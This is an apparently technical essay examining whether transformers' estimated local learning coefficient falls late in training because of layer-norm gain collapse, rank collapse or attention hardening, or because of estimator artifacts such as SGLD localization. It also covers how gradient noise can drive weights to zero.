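Near the end of LR2, several heads drop on both scores. Each attends to one position, which stays the same whatever numbers the sequence contains. Some attend to the previous token, others to the previous input or the previous output. The researchers scored each head separately on input and output tokens and found this hardening mainly on output tokens. On input tokens, where the model makes its predictions, attention stays much softer throughout training.

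The most visible collapse is at the end of the network. The final layer normalization scales each of the residual vector's 64 coordinates by a gain, and the unembedding then computes a weighted sum of the results to produce the prediction. The gains and unembedding weights start to shrink toward the end of LR2. Most of the unembedding weights collapse during LR3, and a large fraction of the gains go to zero over LR3 and LR4. By then the prediction depends on a handful of the 64 coordinates. The layer-norm biases instead spread out for a while and then return to small values, while their average stays close to zero.

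The model has four other layer normalizations, one before each attention layer and each multilayer perceptron. The gains shrink in all of them except the one before the second perceptron. They begin to change about halfway through LR2, earlier than the final gains do, but the collapse doesn't properly spread to them until LR4. It is strongest in the layer normalization before the first attention layer, where many gains end up extremely close to zero, as they do in the final layer normalization. In the other two where they shrink, the gains become small but do not get as close to zero.

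| Component | When it starts to change | When the collapse is clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, smallest singular value | second half of LR2, or earlier | end of LR2 onward |
| Positional encoding | second half of LR2 | LR3 |
| Attention patterns | LR2 | from near the end of LR2 |
| Final gains and unembedding weights | toward the end of LR2 | LR3 and LR4 |
| Gains in earlier layers | halfway through LR2 | LR4, mainly before the first attention layer |

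Nothing in the training set-up explicitly pushed the weights to be small. The researchers used neither weight decay nor dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They therefore describe the collapse as implicit regularization, meaning a tendency toward simpler solutions that comes from the optimizer or the architecture.

### Whether the timing fits

All these changes begin during LR2, while the estimated LLC is still rising steeply. Collapse could still be a cause of the fall, because the complexity the model gains in LR2 could easily hide a smaller loss elsewhere. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the estimate starts to rise more slowly at about the time the embedding begins to collapse. But the rise would slow anyway as the model finished learning its task, so this is weak evidence.

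The difference between LR3 and LR4 is more informative. Estimated complexity falls less in LR3, when most of the unembedding weights collapse, than in LR4, when the collapse spreads to the earlier layers. If the collapse causes the fall, the earlier layer normalizations probably matter more than the final one, even though the final one collapses more dramatically. There is also a mathematical reason to expect this.

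### What a zero gain frees

Suppose that one coordinate of a layer normalization has gain g and that the next layer multiplies this coordinate by N weights, w₁ to w_N. The network's output depends on these numbers only through the N products g·w₁, …, g·w_N. While the coordinate is in use, the loss constrains all N products, and together they contribute N/2 to the LLC. If the best value of every product is zero and the gain is zero, the N weights can vary freely. The gain has to stay at zero, because with any other value the weights would affect the output again. The gain therefore contributes 1/2, and its collapse to zero lowers the LLC by (N − 1)/2.

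In the first attention layer, each coordinate feeds 192 weights, 64 each for the queries, keys and values. A single gain could therefore lower the LLC by up to 95.5, more than the entire fall over LR3 and LR4. The true figure would be smaller. Queries affect the loss only in combination with keys, and values only in combination with the output matrix, so the loss does not determine all 192 products separately.

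At the end of the network, N is 1. The unembedding computes five numbers, but the loss uses only the prediction of y_k, so each final gain g multiplies just one weight, u, that affects the loss. Before the collapse, the loss determines the product u·g, which contributes 1/2 to the LLC. After the collapse, the excess loss behaves like u²g² near zero, which also has an LLC of 1/2, even if both u and g have gone to zero. With the rest of the network held fixed, the collapse of the final gains and unembedding weights therefore doesn't lower the LLC.

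Hoogland and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they count only the freed weights. They note that once a gain is zero, its unembedding weights affect the output only through their product with the layer-norm biases, and many combinations of weights and biases give the same product. If the biases are also zero, the unembedding weights are unconstrained. Both observations are correct. But the unembedding also has its own bias, which can cancel any change in that product, so the layer-norm biases were already free before the collapse. And the unembedding weight becomes free only when the gain becomes constrained, whereas before the collapse a single constraint applied to the two together.

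The final gains could still free weights further back, namely those that write to the coordinates the model no longer reads. A simplified path through the network makes this easy to calculate:

y = u · g · (a · z).

Here z is the list of 64 activations inside the last multilayer perceptron, a is the list of 64 weights that write them to one residual coordinate, g is that coordinate's gain, and u is its unembedding weight. The formula omits the rest of the network and the normalization step itself.

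When the path is in use, the loss determines the 64 products u·g·a_j, and the LLC is 32. There are 66 weights, but the other two directions are free because doubling one factor and halving another leaves the products unchanged. If the best output for this path is zero, the excess loss is u²g²‖a‖² up to constant factors, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) lists the rules for such cases. Constant factors do not affect the coefficient. When terms in separate variables are added, their coefficients add, and when such terms are multiplied, the product has the smallest of their coefficients. When all three factors are zero, the coefficients are 1/2 for u, 1/2 for g and 32 for a, so the LLC is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if g is zero and the other two are not.

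The path also outputs zero when a is zero but u and g are not. Changing any of the 64 weights in a would then change the output, and the LLC is 32. So a path that outputs zero can be complex or simple, depending on which of its factors is zero. If a network started with a at zero and then shrank g to zero, its output and loss would stay the same, but its LLC would fall from 32 to 1/2.

| State of the path | Output | LLC |
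|---|---|---|
| u, g and a all nonzero | nonzero | 32 |
| a = 0, with u and g nonzero | zero | 32 |
| g = 0, with u and a nonzero | zero | 1/2 |
| u = g = 0, with a nonzero | zero | 1/2 |

The collapse argument requires this kind of fall, but the fall would be smaller in a real transformer. A coordinate with zero gain still counts toward the mean and standard deviation in layer normalization, so it affects the scale of the other coordinates. The weights that write to it are therefore not entirely free to vary.

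### When another coordinate carries the same signal

A bigger problem is that the path is not alone. Give the model a second coordinate that reads the same 64 activations:

y = u₁g₁(a₁ · z) + u₂g₂(a₂ · z).

There are now 132 weights, but the output still depends on only 64 numbers, the entries of u₁g₁a₁ + u₂g₂a₂. The LLC is 32. If g₁ goes to zero, the second path can still produce any output that the two could produce together, so the LLC stays at 32. The 66 weights on the first path had already added nothing to the LLC, because the second path could cancel the effect of any change in them.

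The same is true for all 64 residual coordinates. In this simplified setting, the paths from the last perceptron to the prediction have an LLC of 32 whether the model uses 64 coordinates or just one. By this measure, reading the prediction from a few coordinates is no simpler than reading it from all of them.

A collapse lowers the LLC if the lost coordinate could carry something that no other coordinate could. For example, suppose the first coordinate reads 64 activations that the second cannot read. The two paths then contribute 32 each, and the total falls from 64 to 32.5 when g₁ goes to zero. The model can no longer use those activations, so the loss will stay the same only if they were of no use for the task.

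The coordinate must carry a unique signal, or the LLC won't fall, but that signal must matter very little, or the loss will rise. Such signals may well exist. During the same stages, the model gets worse at handling unusually large inputs, which are rare in the training data, so it may be losing computations that mattered mainly for those inputs. But nobody has identified such a signal or shown that it passed through the collapsed coordinates.

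Every vector that reaches the first attention layer is the sum of an embedded token, which lies in a space of at most five dimensions, and one of 16 positional vectors. Together these vectors span at most 21 dimensions, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cannot increase that number. The 64 coordinates are therefore redundant. They carry at most 21 independent signals, so in general up to 43 gains could go to zero without the attention layer losing any information. Losing those 43 gains would not lower the LLC. It can fall, by up to 95.5 per gain, only once too few coordinates remain to carry all the signals.

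How soon this happens depends on the other collapses. When the embedding and the positional encoding lose directions and share those that remain, there are fewer than 21 signals to carry, so even more gains can vanish without any effect. Losing those directions may also lower the LLC directly, and Hoogland and colleagues give a separate argument for this.

### Counting lost directions in a product of matrices

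Hoogland and colleagues consider two linear transformations in a row. If the first one's rank drops from r to r′, the second receives r − r′ fewer independent signals. If the second has D₃ outputs, D₃(r − r′) of its components no longer affect its output, and they argue that the LLC should fall by half that number. They add that the relation is unclear in the actual model, where the rank does not drop exactly and there is a layer normalization between the two transformations.

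We can test the count without those complications on a model that computes y = BAx, where A and B are 10-by-10 matrices. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe published its exact learning coefficients in 2005, and *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) credits them with solving the problem for every combination of sizes and ranks.

If A and B are both invertible, the LLC is 50, because the output depends on the 200 weights only through the 100 entries of the product BA, and the loss determines each entry. If A drops to rank 6 and the resulting product is the one that fits the data, the simple count gives 10 × 4 = 40 free components of B, so the LLC should fall by 20, to 30.

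If B is still invertible, the LLC remains at 50. The 40 components of B are free only while 40 components of A stay at zero. Those components of A are now constrained, because with B invertible, any change in them would change the output. The number of freed components therefore equals the number of newly constrained ones. More generally, when B is invertible, changing A alone can produce any small change in the product, so all 100 entries of the product count toward the LLC, whatever the rank of A.

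If A is held fixed and only B varies, the LLC does fall from 50 to 30, as the simple count predicts. This is the weight-refined LLC of B, which Wang and colleagues measured for single attention heads. Even a fall this large in the refined LLC of one component therefore need not mean that the LLC of the whole network has fallen.

The LLC does fall a little if both matrices drop to rank 6. Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula, which Liu and Suzuki (2024) print in *Learning under Singularity*, covers several cases. For M inputs, H hidden units, N outputs and a true product of rank r, the case that applies here is

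λ = MN/2 − (H + r − M − N)²/8.

The formula gives the lowest LLC among all pairs of matrices with a given product. When all three sizes are 10 and r = 6, that is 50 − 16/8 = 48, and a pair in which both matrices have rank 6 has this LLC.

One can also get this result by hand. With suitable axes, the product splits into a 6-by-6 block that is in use, two 6-by-4 blocks beside it and a 4-by-4 block that is zero. The loss constrains the 84 entries of the first three blocks in the ordinary way, so they contribute 42. The last block is the product of two 4-by-4 zero matrices, and both must change to produce any output. The loss therefore grows more slowly than usual, and the formula gives 6 for this block instead of 8, for a total of 48.

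In this example, the same product of rank 6 can have an LLC of 50 or 48, depending on how the two matrices factor it, so the LLC depends on the network's parameters and not only on its function. The target also matters. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that the learning coefficient in this kind of regression depends on the true rank, which is usually what statisticians want to find out.

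Square matrices are an unfavourable case for the collapse argument, though. The embedding maps 5 numbers to 64, and the first attention layer maps 64 to 192. For a plain product of matrices with these sizes, the LLC is 480 when the embedding has rank 5. If the embedding drops to rank 4, the simple count gives a fall of 96, because 192 weights in the attention layer become free. But 64 weights in the embedding must then stay at zero, so the actual fall is (192 − 64)/2 = 64, which agrees with Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula for this case.

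| Inputs, hidden units, outputs | What loses rank | LLC before | LLC after, by the simple count | Exact LLC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | A falls to 6; B stays invertible | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10, 10, 10 | A and B both fall to 6 | 50 | 30 | 48 |
| 5, 64, 192 | A falls from 5 to 4; B keeps full rank | 480 | 384 | 416 |

So rank collapse can lower the LLC a lot when a narrow signal feeds many weights. The fall of 64 in the last example is larger than the fall the researchers measured in the whole model. I still don't think the embedding is a likely explanation. Its smallest singular value never reaches zero, the positional vectors may still use the direction that the tokens give up, and the attention layer is not a plain matrix with 192 separate outputs. The timing also fits poorly, because the embedding collapses mainly in LR2, whereas most of the fall in the LLC comes in LR4.

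### Fixed attention patterns

The argument about attention heads is the weakest of the set. Hoogland and colleagues consider a head that always attends to the same positions and never to certain others. The output that it adds to the residual stream at position j is

O_ij = Σ_k (W_O)_ik V_k,l(j),

where l(j) is the one position that it attends to from j, V holds the value vectors, one column for each token, and W_O is the head's output matrix. If the head never attends to some token, the corresponding column of V has no effect. The researchers conclude that a column of W_O has no effect either, and that the LLC must fall.

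That last step does not follow from the formula. The columns of W_O correspond to the coordinates k of the value vectors, and the sum runs over all of them for every token the head attends to, so ignoring a token leaves no column of W_O unused. It does leave a column of V unused, but that column isn't a set of parameters. The model calculates it from the token's residual vector, using the same value weights it uses for every other token.

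A weaker version of the argument might work, but only for heads that attend only to outputs. In those heads, value weights that respond only to inputs would be free because they have no effect. But the embedding collapse has put inputs and outputs into the same four dimensions, which leaves few directions that belong to inputs alone. A head with a fixed pattern on output tokens may also still use all its value weights on input tokens, where attention remains soft.

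The researchers note that the argument can't apply to heads that attend to the previous token or the current one, since such heads attend to every token from somewhere in the sequence. It could still apply to heads that attend only to previous inputs or only to previous outputs, but the researchers say it is unclear how little attention a token must receive to count as ignored, and whether any head in the model meets that threshold.

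A hard attention pattern makes the query and key weights less important. The head's softmax gives nearly all the attention to a position whose score is far above the rest. With two positions and a difference of 7 between their scores, the higher-scoring one gets 99.9% of the attention, and a small change in the scores changes that share by only about a thousandth as much. But as long as the scores are finite, the loss still depends on the weights in the same quadratic way as before, only more weakly, so the true LLC is unchanged.

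### What remains unproved

All the arguments depend on this difference between very small and zero. In the simplified path, the LLC is 32 when a is zero and g is 0.001, and it becomes 1/2 only when g is exactly zero. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning requires a complete collapse, in the limit of infinite data. They expect that in practice weights below some threshold can count as zero, but they don't derive that threshold. When they plot how far the collapse has gone in each layer, they count gains below 0.1. Reducing a gain from 1 to 0.1 makes the loss a hundred times less sensitive to the weights behind it but leaves the true LLC unchanged.

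They also say that even if the arguments are right, collapse may not explain the whole fall, and that they may have missed other causes. Estimated complexity also falls in sorting transformers without layer normalization, which supports this caution, but those networks are too different from the regression model to show how much of its fall comes from its gains.

The size of the fall doesn't help settle whether the collapse explains it. Losing a gain in the first attention layer could lower the LLC by nothing or by more than 90, depending on which coordinates carry unique signals. The collapse argument is therefore compatible with the measured fall of 56, but equally compatible with a fall of 5 or 200. Predicting the size would require counting the independent signals that each layer normalization carries before and after the collapse.

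Hoogland and colleagues did not test whether the collapse causes the fall. Retraining the model with all its gains fixed at 1 would show whether the estimate still falls. Another test would be to set the smallest gains in a checkpoint from the end of LR4 to exactly zero and estimate the LLC again. If the estimate hardly changed, those gains would already have been effectively zero for the sampler. Estimating the weight-refined LLC of each layer through LR3 and LR4 would show where the falls are largest although, as in the matrix example, a fall in one layer may not carry over to the whole model.

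## Could the estimator produce a fall by itself?

The estimator could, in principle, produce a fall by itself. It moves the weights a finite distance and measures how much worse the network gets, so the estimate can fall when the network becomes less sensitive to some of its weights, even though the true LLC is unchanged. In the regression model, the most likely source of such an error is the localization term that holds the sampler near the checkpoint. Sampling noise is too small to explain LR3 and LR4. The error that arises when a checkpoint is not at a minimum is very probably too small as well, but it could explain LM3, which is a much smaller fall.

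### How localization lowers an estimate

Take a single weight with loss aw², whose true LLC is 1/2. With localization, the sampler draws w from a density proportional to exp(−(2nβa + γ)w²/2), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβa + γ). The average excess loss is a times that variance, and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = nβa / (2nβa + γ).

When nβa = 10γ, the estimate is 0.476, close to the true LLC of 1/2. When nβa = 0.1γ, it is 0.083. A hundredfold drop in curvature would therefore lower the estimate by 0.39 without changing the true LLC.

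With many weights, each direction near a quadratic minimum contributes separately to the estimate. A direction with curvature h (an eigenvalue of the Hessian, equal to 2a in the example) contributes half of h/(h + γ/nβ). The estimate therefore roughly counts the directions whose curvature is well above γ/nβ, each adding about 1/2. For the regression model, with nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3, this threshold is 0.2. One version of the paper lists settings that imply γ = 66.7, which would raise the threshold to 1.

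If about 143 directions flattened in this way, the estimate would drop by 56, which is the entire fall over LR3 and LR4. The model has 51,717 weights, and 143 is less than 0.3% of that, so the error is easily large enough to matter.

### Why layer normalization makes this more likely

Layer normalization divides its input by the standard deviation, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. *From Global to Local* lists this among the symmetries that make the loss landscapes of neural networks degenerate. In the regression model, every component that reads from the residual stream normalizes it first. The embedding, the positional encoding and the output weights of the attention layers and perceptrons could therefore double together without changing the predictions, except for the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the variance.

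The sampler does not adjust for such growth. Moving a weight vector of length 1 sideways by 0.1 turns it by about six degrees, but the same move turns a vector of length 10 by only about half a degree. If the loss depends only on the direction of the vector, the curvature of the loss is inversely proportional to the square of the vector's length. The table shows values for one sideways direction as the weights grow, starting from nβa = 10γ.

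| Length of the weight vector | nβa/γ | Estimated contribution | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.476 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

There is also a reason to expect the weights to grow. If rescaling a group of weights never changes the loss, the gradient has no component along the weight vector, so each step of plain gradient descent is at right angles to the vector and makes it slightly longer. Weight decay would counteract this growth, but the regression model was trained without it. The argument holds only loosely for optimizers that rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

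Hoogland and colleagues plot the norms of the model's weights over training but give no values in the text. An overall norm would be a poor guide because many gains and unembedding weights shrink during LR3 and LR4, which could hide growth in the weights that write to the residual stream. The norms of those weights matter, as does the curvature in the directions they span.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, makes the width of the localization proportional to the norm of each checkpoint's weights. If all of a network's weights grew by the same factor, this would largely avoid the problem, because γ would fall at the same rate as the curvature.

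Shrinking gains can also lower the estimate. With γ = 13.3, a weight that the loss does not constrain moves about 0.27 from its starting value during sampling, or 0.12 with γ = 66.7. The estimate is therefore nearly the same for a gain of 0.1 as for a gain of zero, although the true LLC falls only at exactly zero. The lower estimate still reflects a real change, because the network has become less sensitive to the weights behind that gain at the scale of the sampler's perturbations. But the estimate alone cannot show whether those weights have no effect or only a smaller one.

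### What the curvature measurements rule out

If localization were strong enough to dominate in every direction, the estimate would measure curvature. Cai's formulas show that, at a minimum of the loss, it would be approximately nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), so the curves of the estimate and the trace would have the same shape.

In the regression run, though, curvature began to fall well before the estimate did and was rising again by LR4, when the estimate had its larger fall. So the estimate does not simply track total curvature. Uniform growth of the weights is also hard to reconcile with LR4, because it would have lowered the largest eigenvalues along with the small ones.

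Small eigenvalues could still be responsible for the fall, because the trace and the largest eigenvalues reveal little about them. As an invented example, suppose a network has 10 directions with curvature 100 and 300 with curvature 1, and the threshold γ/nβ is 0.2. The trace is 1,300 and the estimated LLC is 130. If the 10 large curvatures double and the 300 small ones fall to 0.1, the trace rises to 2,030 but the estimate falls to 55, even though the true LLC is 155 in both cases.

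Repeating the estimates with a weaker γ would help separate the two explanations. A fall that came only from localization would shrink as γ/nβ became smaller, because every quadratic direction would again contribute nearly 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues varied the sampling settings systematically, but the results they show are for the final checkpoint. They then checked the chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints to make sure the sampler behaved properly. This does not establish whether the difference between the start of LR3 and the end of LR4 would remain under a different γ.

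The larger regression transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* provide an indirect test. Their complexity was estimated with γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30, which puts the threshold 600 times lower than in the first model, and the estimates still fell late in all 24 runs. This is the best evidence that localization isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive. A chain of 4,000 steps may be too short to explore very flat directions, in which case its limited length would itself localize the chain.

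### How far the samples stray

The high sampling temperature creates a further difficulty. Since the estimate is nβ times the average excess loss, a rise of 170 at nβ = 66.7 means that the excess loss rose by about 2.5. If the curve started near zero, the sampled networks at step 40,000 had a squared error about 2.5 higher than the checkpoint they started from. For comparison, a model that always answers zero has an error of 4.125. (The researchers' own rule of thumb, nβ = m/log m for batches of m sequences, would give nβ = 148 and an excess of about 1.1.)

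These disturbances are large enough that the estimate describes a wide neighbourhood of the checkpoint, whereas the LLC is defined in the limit of small tolerances. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the bias as proportional to 1/log(nβ), which would make it about 2.7 times as large at nβ = 66.7 as at the theoretical value of 75,600. The paper recommends estimating the LLC at several temperatures and extrapolating to remove the bias. It also recommends raising nβ in preference to adding a localization term.

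Changes in the estimate are more trustworthy than its absolute values because subtracting one estimate from another removes any error that is the same at every checkpoint. Subtraction doesn't remove errors that depend on the local geometry, which changes during a fall.

### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, on the assumption that no nearby parameters do better. In the middle of training some usually do, and the sampler drifts towards them. Cai works out the extreme case, a straight slope with no curvature at all. In the notation used here, the estimate is

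λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖∇ℓ‖²/γ,

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the steepness of the slope. It is negative, which no true LLC can be. Cai also found negative values in practice, in five small networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. Their average estimate was −3,161 after the first pass through the data and did not become positive until the ninth.

This error usually shrinks as training settles, which makes the estimate rise. It would have to grow to cause a fall. One possible cause of such growth is the regression model's learning rate, which was still increasing for most of this period. Larger training steps can leave a network higher above the floor of a valley, where the sampler can easily find lower loss.

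This explanation is very unlikely, however, because the fall is so large. To lower the estimate by 56, moving downhill would have to reduce the sampled networks' loss by 56/66.7, or 0.84. Even for LR3 alone, the reduction would have to be 0.18. If improvements that large had been possible near the checkpoints, training should have found some of them, yet the loss hardly changed over those 280,000 steps.

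A chain can also escape from the checkpoint's neighbourhood and settle somewhere with lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues look for escapes by plotting the running estimate for each chain, and they choose the smallest γ that keeps chains from escaping. A stronger γ helps prevent escapes but makes the estimate more dependent on curvature.

### Tests of the sampler

Some doubts about the estimator concern SGLD itself, which only approximates the intended distribution because its gradients are noisy and its steps are finite. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with a slower method that corrects for step-size errors by accepting or rejecting each move. The two gave similar estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 samples. But that test used γ = 1 and the theoretical temperature, so localization was much weaker than in the first regression model.

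*From Global to Local* compares SGLD estimates at minima of deep linear networks that differ in how degenerate they are. The estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. If a network moved from a typical minimum to one of the most degenerate, the estimates would correctly show a fall but exaggerate its size. Part of the measured fall of 56 could therefore be exaggeration, even if the model did become simpler.

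The benchmark also scores each sampler by how often it puts two minima in the right order. Samplers with adaptive step sizes did this well over a wider range of settings than plain SGLD, the method Hoogland and colleagues used. *From Global to Local* also follows single attention heads of a four-layer language model through training, where the true LLCs are unknown. SGLD gave less consistent curves there than an adaptive sampler, and when the step size was too large it could return plausible but wrong values without obvious warning. Lau and colleagues found that the local geometry varies too much between neighbourhoods for one step size to suit them all, so accuracy at one checkpoint does not guarantee it at another. The networks with known LLCs are deep linear ones at or near a minimum, so the estimates have not been tested for accuracy with layer normalization or in the middle of training.

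Random error is less of a concern, since both regression falls are larger than the average noise between sampling seeds and appear in all five training runs. The estimates get noisier towards the end of training, but the noise in LR4 would have to be several times the average to explain the fall there. Comparing the falls with the noise and repeating the training runs can't detect a systematic error, because every estimate used the same γ and nβ.

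Hoogland and colleagues also checked whether their choice of loss mattered. Singular learning theory requires a loss built from independent observations, but a transformer makes several overlapping predictions on each sequence. When they switched to a loss that meets this requirement, the checkpoints they compared kept the same ranking by estimated complexity.

### When different estimators disagree

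In Cai's digit classifiers, the choice of estimator can determine whether the estimated LLC rises or falls late in training. The usual estimator measures how far the loss rises above the checkpoint's loss, but the reference could also be the lowest average loss that the chain visits, or the lowest that it reaches at the end of training. In 2019, Toru Imai proposed an estimator that needs no reference value because it uses the variance of the loss along the chain. Multiplied by (nβ)², this variance also converges to the LLC in theory. The random choice of examples used to measure the loss inflates the variance, so Cai measured the loss of each sampled network many times and subtracted the excess.

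| Method | Change from the 40th to the 100th pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Loss above the checkpoint (the usual estimator) | +120.7 |
| Loss above the lowest point on the chain | −25.9 |
| Loss above the lowest point at the final checkpoint | −411.9 |
| Variance, uncorrected | −242.2 |
| Variance, corrected for measurement noise | +48.3 |

The usual estimator and the corrected variance both rise. This is mildly reassuring about the regression transformers, because it suggests that the usual method doesn't produce a late fall in every network. The running-total transformer's estimate, which levels off without falling, suggests the same.

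The agreement between the two methods is weaker than it looks, though. Before the 40th pass, Cai's corrected variance fell steeply while the usual estimate rose, and removing the effect of the local slope also removed the late rise. Cai therefore treats these numbers as measurements at a particular scale, not as LLCs. The results come from one small architecture without layer normalization, so they cannot establish what happened in the transformers.

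### The fall in LM3

LM3 is much more vulnerable to these errors than LR3 or LR4. Its localization threshold is 100/21.7, or 4.6, which is 23 times higher than the regression model's, so the estimator may only partly count many more directions. A small change in their curvature could easily alter the estimate by 1.57.

A slope in the loss could have the same effect. At nβ = 21.7, moving downhill would need to lower the sampled networks' loss by only 0.072. A reduction of that size may well have been possible, because the language model was about to form the induction heads that would improve its predictions in LM4.

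A difficulty with this explanation is that the slope would have to steepen between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and something would then have to outweigh its effect in LM4, when the estimate rises even though the model is still improving. LM3 recurs in all five training runs, so chance is an unlikely cause, but a systematic error would also recur if the runs all passed through the same stages.

Imai's variance estimator could help test whether a steeper slope caused LM3. On a straight slope, it rises by exactly as much as the usual estimate falls. If a steeper slope was the cause, the two estimates should move in opposite directions between steps 6,500 and 8,500. If both fell, a steeper slope would be an unlikely cause, although localization could still be responsible. Without such a test, LM3 is only weak evidence that a language model became simpler during training.

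## Why would training move to a simpler solution when the loss hardly changes?

Singular learning theory gives a reason to prefer the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, but it doesn't explain why a network would reach that solution only late in training. The cause is probably the optimizer. Random variation between training batches can drive weights to zero and hold them there, or move a network slowly through a set of equally good solutions. Researchers have worked out both effects in settings much simpler than the transformers whose LLC falls, and nobody has shown that either effect causes the fall.

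### What the free energy formula favours

Suppose two regions of parameter space have the same loss, but one has an LLC of 100 and the other an LLC of 60. With 10,000 samples, the free energy formula makes the simpler region's free energy lower by 40 × ln 10,000, or about 368 nats. The posterior therefore puts about e^368, or 10^160, times as much probability in the simpler region.

Daniel Murfet, who had the idea of dividing training into stages by the LLC curve, has said that he predicted falls of this kind in mid-2023 by a simple manipulation of the formula. The prediction deserves some credit, because other theories of learning did not suggest falls. But the prediction was only that such stages should exist. The formula doesn't give the step at which a fall should start, how long it should last or which weights should change.

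Hoogland and colleagues report that the regression model's loss also fell slightly, by 0.07 in LR3 and 0.05 in LR4, compared with 2.21 in LR2. Even small improvements matter because the formula multiplies the loss by n. With n at 10 million, roughly the number of sequences seen before LR3, lowering the LLC by 56 lowers the result by about 910 nats, the same as lowering the loss by 0.00009. The measured improvement in the loss is more than a thousand times larger than that.

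Taken literally, the formula favours the later solution almost entirely because that solution is more accurate. Simplicity would matter more if noisy training resembled sampling at a high temperature, which has much the same effect as reducing n.

### Why a Bayesian posterior would not wait

The usual Bayesian switch, from a simple region to a more accurate but more complex one, happens because the number of samples, n, grows. If the later region is both simpler and at least as accurate, no such crossover occurs, because the two main terms of the formula favour that region whether n is 100 or 10 million.

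Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal posterior would not have concentrated in the more complex region to begin with. They suggest that the delay in reaching the simpler region comes from one of the differences between Bayesian inference and gradient training.

The formula's smaller terms could explain a late switch to the simpler region, because they include a constant that depends on how much prior probability a region has. In the example with LLCs of 100 and 60, a constant penalty of 300 nats on the simpler region would make the posterior prefer the complex one until n reached about 1,800. Delaying the switch until 10 million samples would take a penalty of about 645 nats. This is possible in principle, but nobody has estimated the constant for a transformer.

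A more natural explanation is that a posterior covers all regions of weight space at once, whereas a network is at a single point and moves in small steps. Layer-norm gains normally start at 1. Even if a solution with most gains at zero would have been better from the start, training can reach it only if something moves the gains there. While the model is learning its task, the weights move mainly because its predictions have large errors. A theory of the fall in complexity has to identify what moves the weights after those errors are gone.

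### Linear networks that only become more complex

The best-understood theory of learning in stages concerns deep linear networks, and Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli as its source. In this theory, a network moves from one saddle to the next. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions away from it, so training slows near it and then speeds up again.

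In a two-layer linear network with small, suitably aligned starting weights, each pattern in the data has its own equation. If c is the strength of the pattern in the data and a is the strength with which the network has learned it, then

da/dt = 2a(c − a).

A pattern's strength a grows slowly while it is tiny, quickly in the middle and slowly again near its final value c. If a starts at 0.001, a pattern with c = 4 reaches half its final strength at time 1.04, and one with c = 1 at time 3.45. The network therefore learns strong patterns first and weaker ones later.

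The right-hand side is positive whenever a is between 0 and c, so a pattern that starts small can only grow. If a started above c, it would decline to c but not to zero. The network's rank, the number of patterns it has learned, therefore rises in steps and never falls, so this theory predicts no falls in complexity.

That conclusion depends on leaving out noise, the random difference between one batch's gradient and the average over all the data. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, added such noise to the linear network. With noise of amplitude ζ and a learning rate η, they found that the learned strength goes to zero if

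c < ηζ²/2.

The network loses the pattern even though the pattern is real and learning it would lower the loss. If ζ² = 2, the threshold equals the learning rate, so a pattern with c = 0.3 survives at a learning rate of 0.2 but disappears at 0.4. A network that learned the pattern at 0.2 would lose it if the rate later doubled, so the same theory allows complexity to fall once it includes noise.

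### How noise can drive a weight to zero

Noise can push a weight toward zero when its effect is proportional to the weight. Suppose that half of all batches multiply a weight by 0.7 and the other half multiply it by 1.4. Without noise, every batch would multiply the weight by the average factor, 1.05, and it would grow by 5% per step. But with noise, one batch of each kind multiplies it by 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98. After 500 of each, the weight is about 0.00004 of its original size.

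The learning rate determines which way this goes. Halving it halves each change, so the factors become 0.85 and 1.2. Their product is 1.02, and after the same 1,000 steps the weight has grown about 20,000-fold. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, gives the general rule, which is that the weight collapses if the average logarithm of these factors is negative. To a good approximation, this requires

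η > −2E[h]/E[h²],

where h is the curvature of the loss at zero for a single batch and E is the average over batches. The numerator measures how strongly the data push the weight away from zero on average, and the denominator grows with the noise.

Gradient noise can drive weights to zero and keep them there only if the gradient of every batch vanishes at zero. Chen and colleagues call a set of parameters invariant if training can never leave it, whatever the batches, batch size or learning rate. Such sets usually come from symmetries of the network. Examples are the set where all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and the set where two neurons are identical. Noise attracts the weights to an invariant set if it is strong enough relative to the curvature of the loss around the set. The strength of the noise scales with the learning rate divided by the batch size. With enough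 noise, a network can even settle at a local maximum of the loss, where a Bayesian posterior with many samples would never concentrate.

Large image classifiers show a similar simplification. Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with SGD and counted the independent neurons in each layer, leaving out those that had almost vanished and counting near-duplicates once. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but the number of independent neurons kept falling as training continued at the same high learning rate. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, although batch size had more complicated effects. Chen and colleagues did not estimate the LLC, so it is unclear whether it also fell.

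### Gains and the weights they multiply

A layer-norm gain and the weight that reads from it form a similar symmetry. Write x for a coordinate after layer normalization has centred and scaled it, g for its gain, b for its bias and u for the unembedding weight. The coordinate contributes

u(gx + b)

to the prediction. If the bias is zero, flipping the signs of u and g leaves the contribution unchanged, since (−u)(−g)x = ugx. With a nonzero bias, b has to change sign as well.

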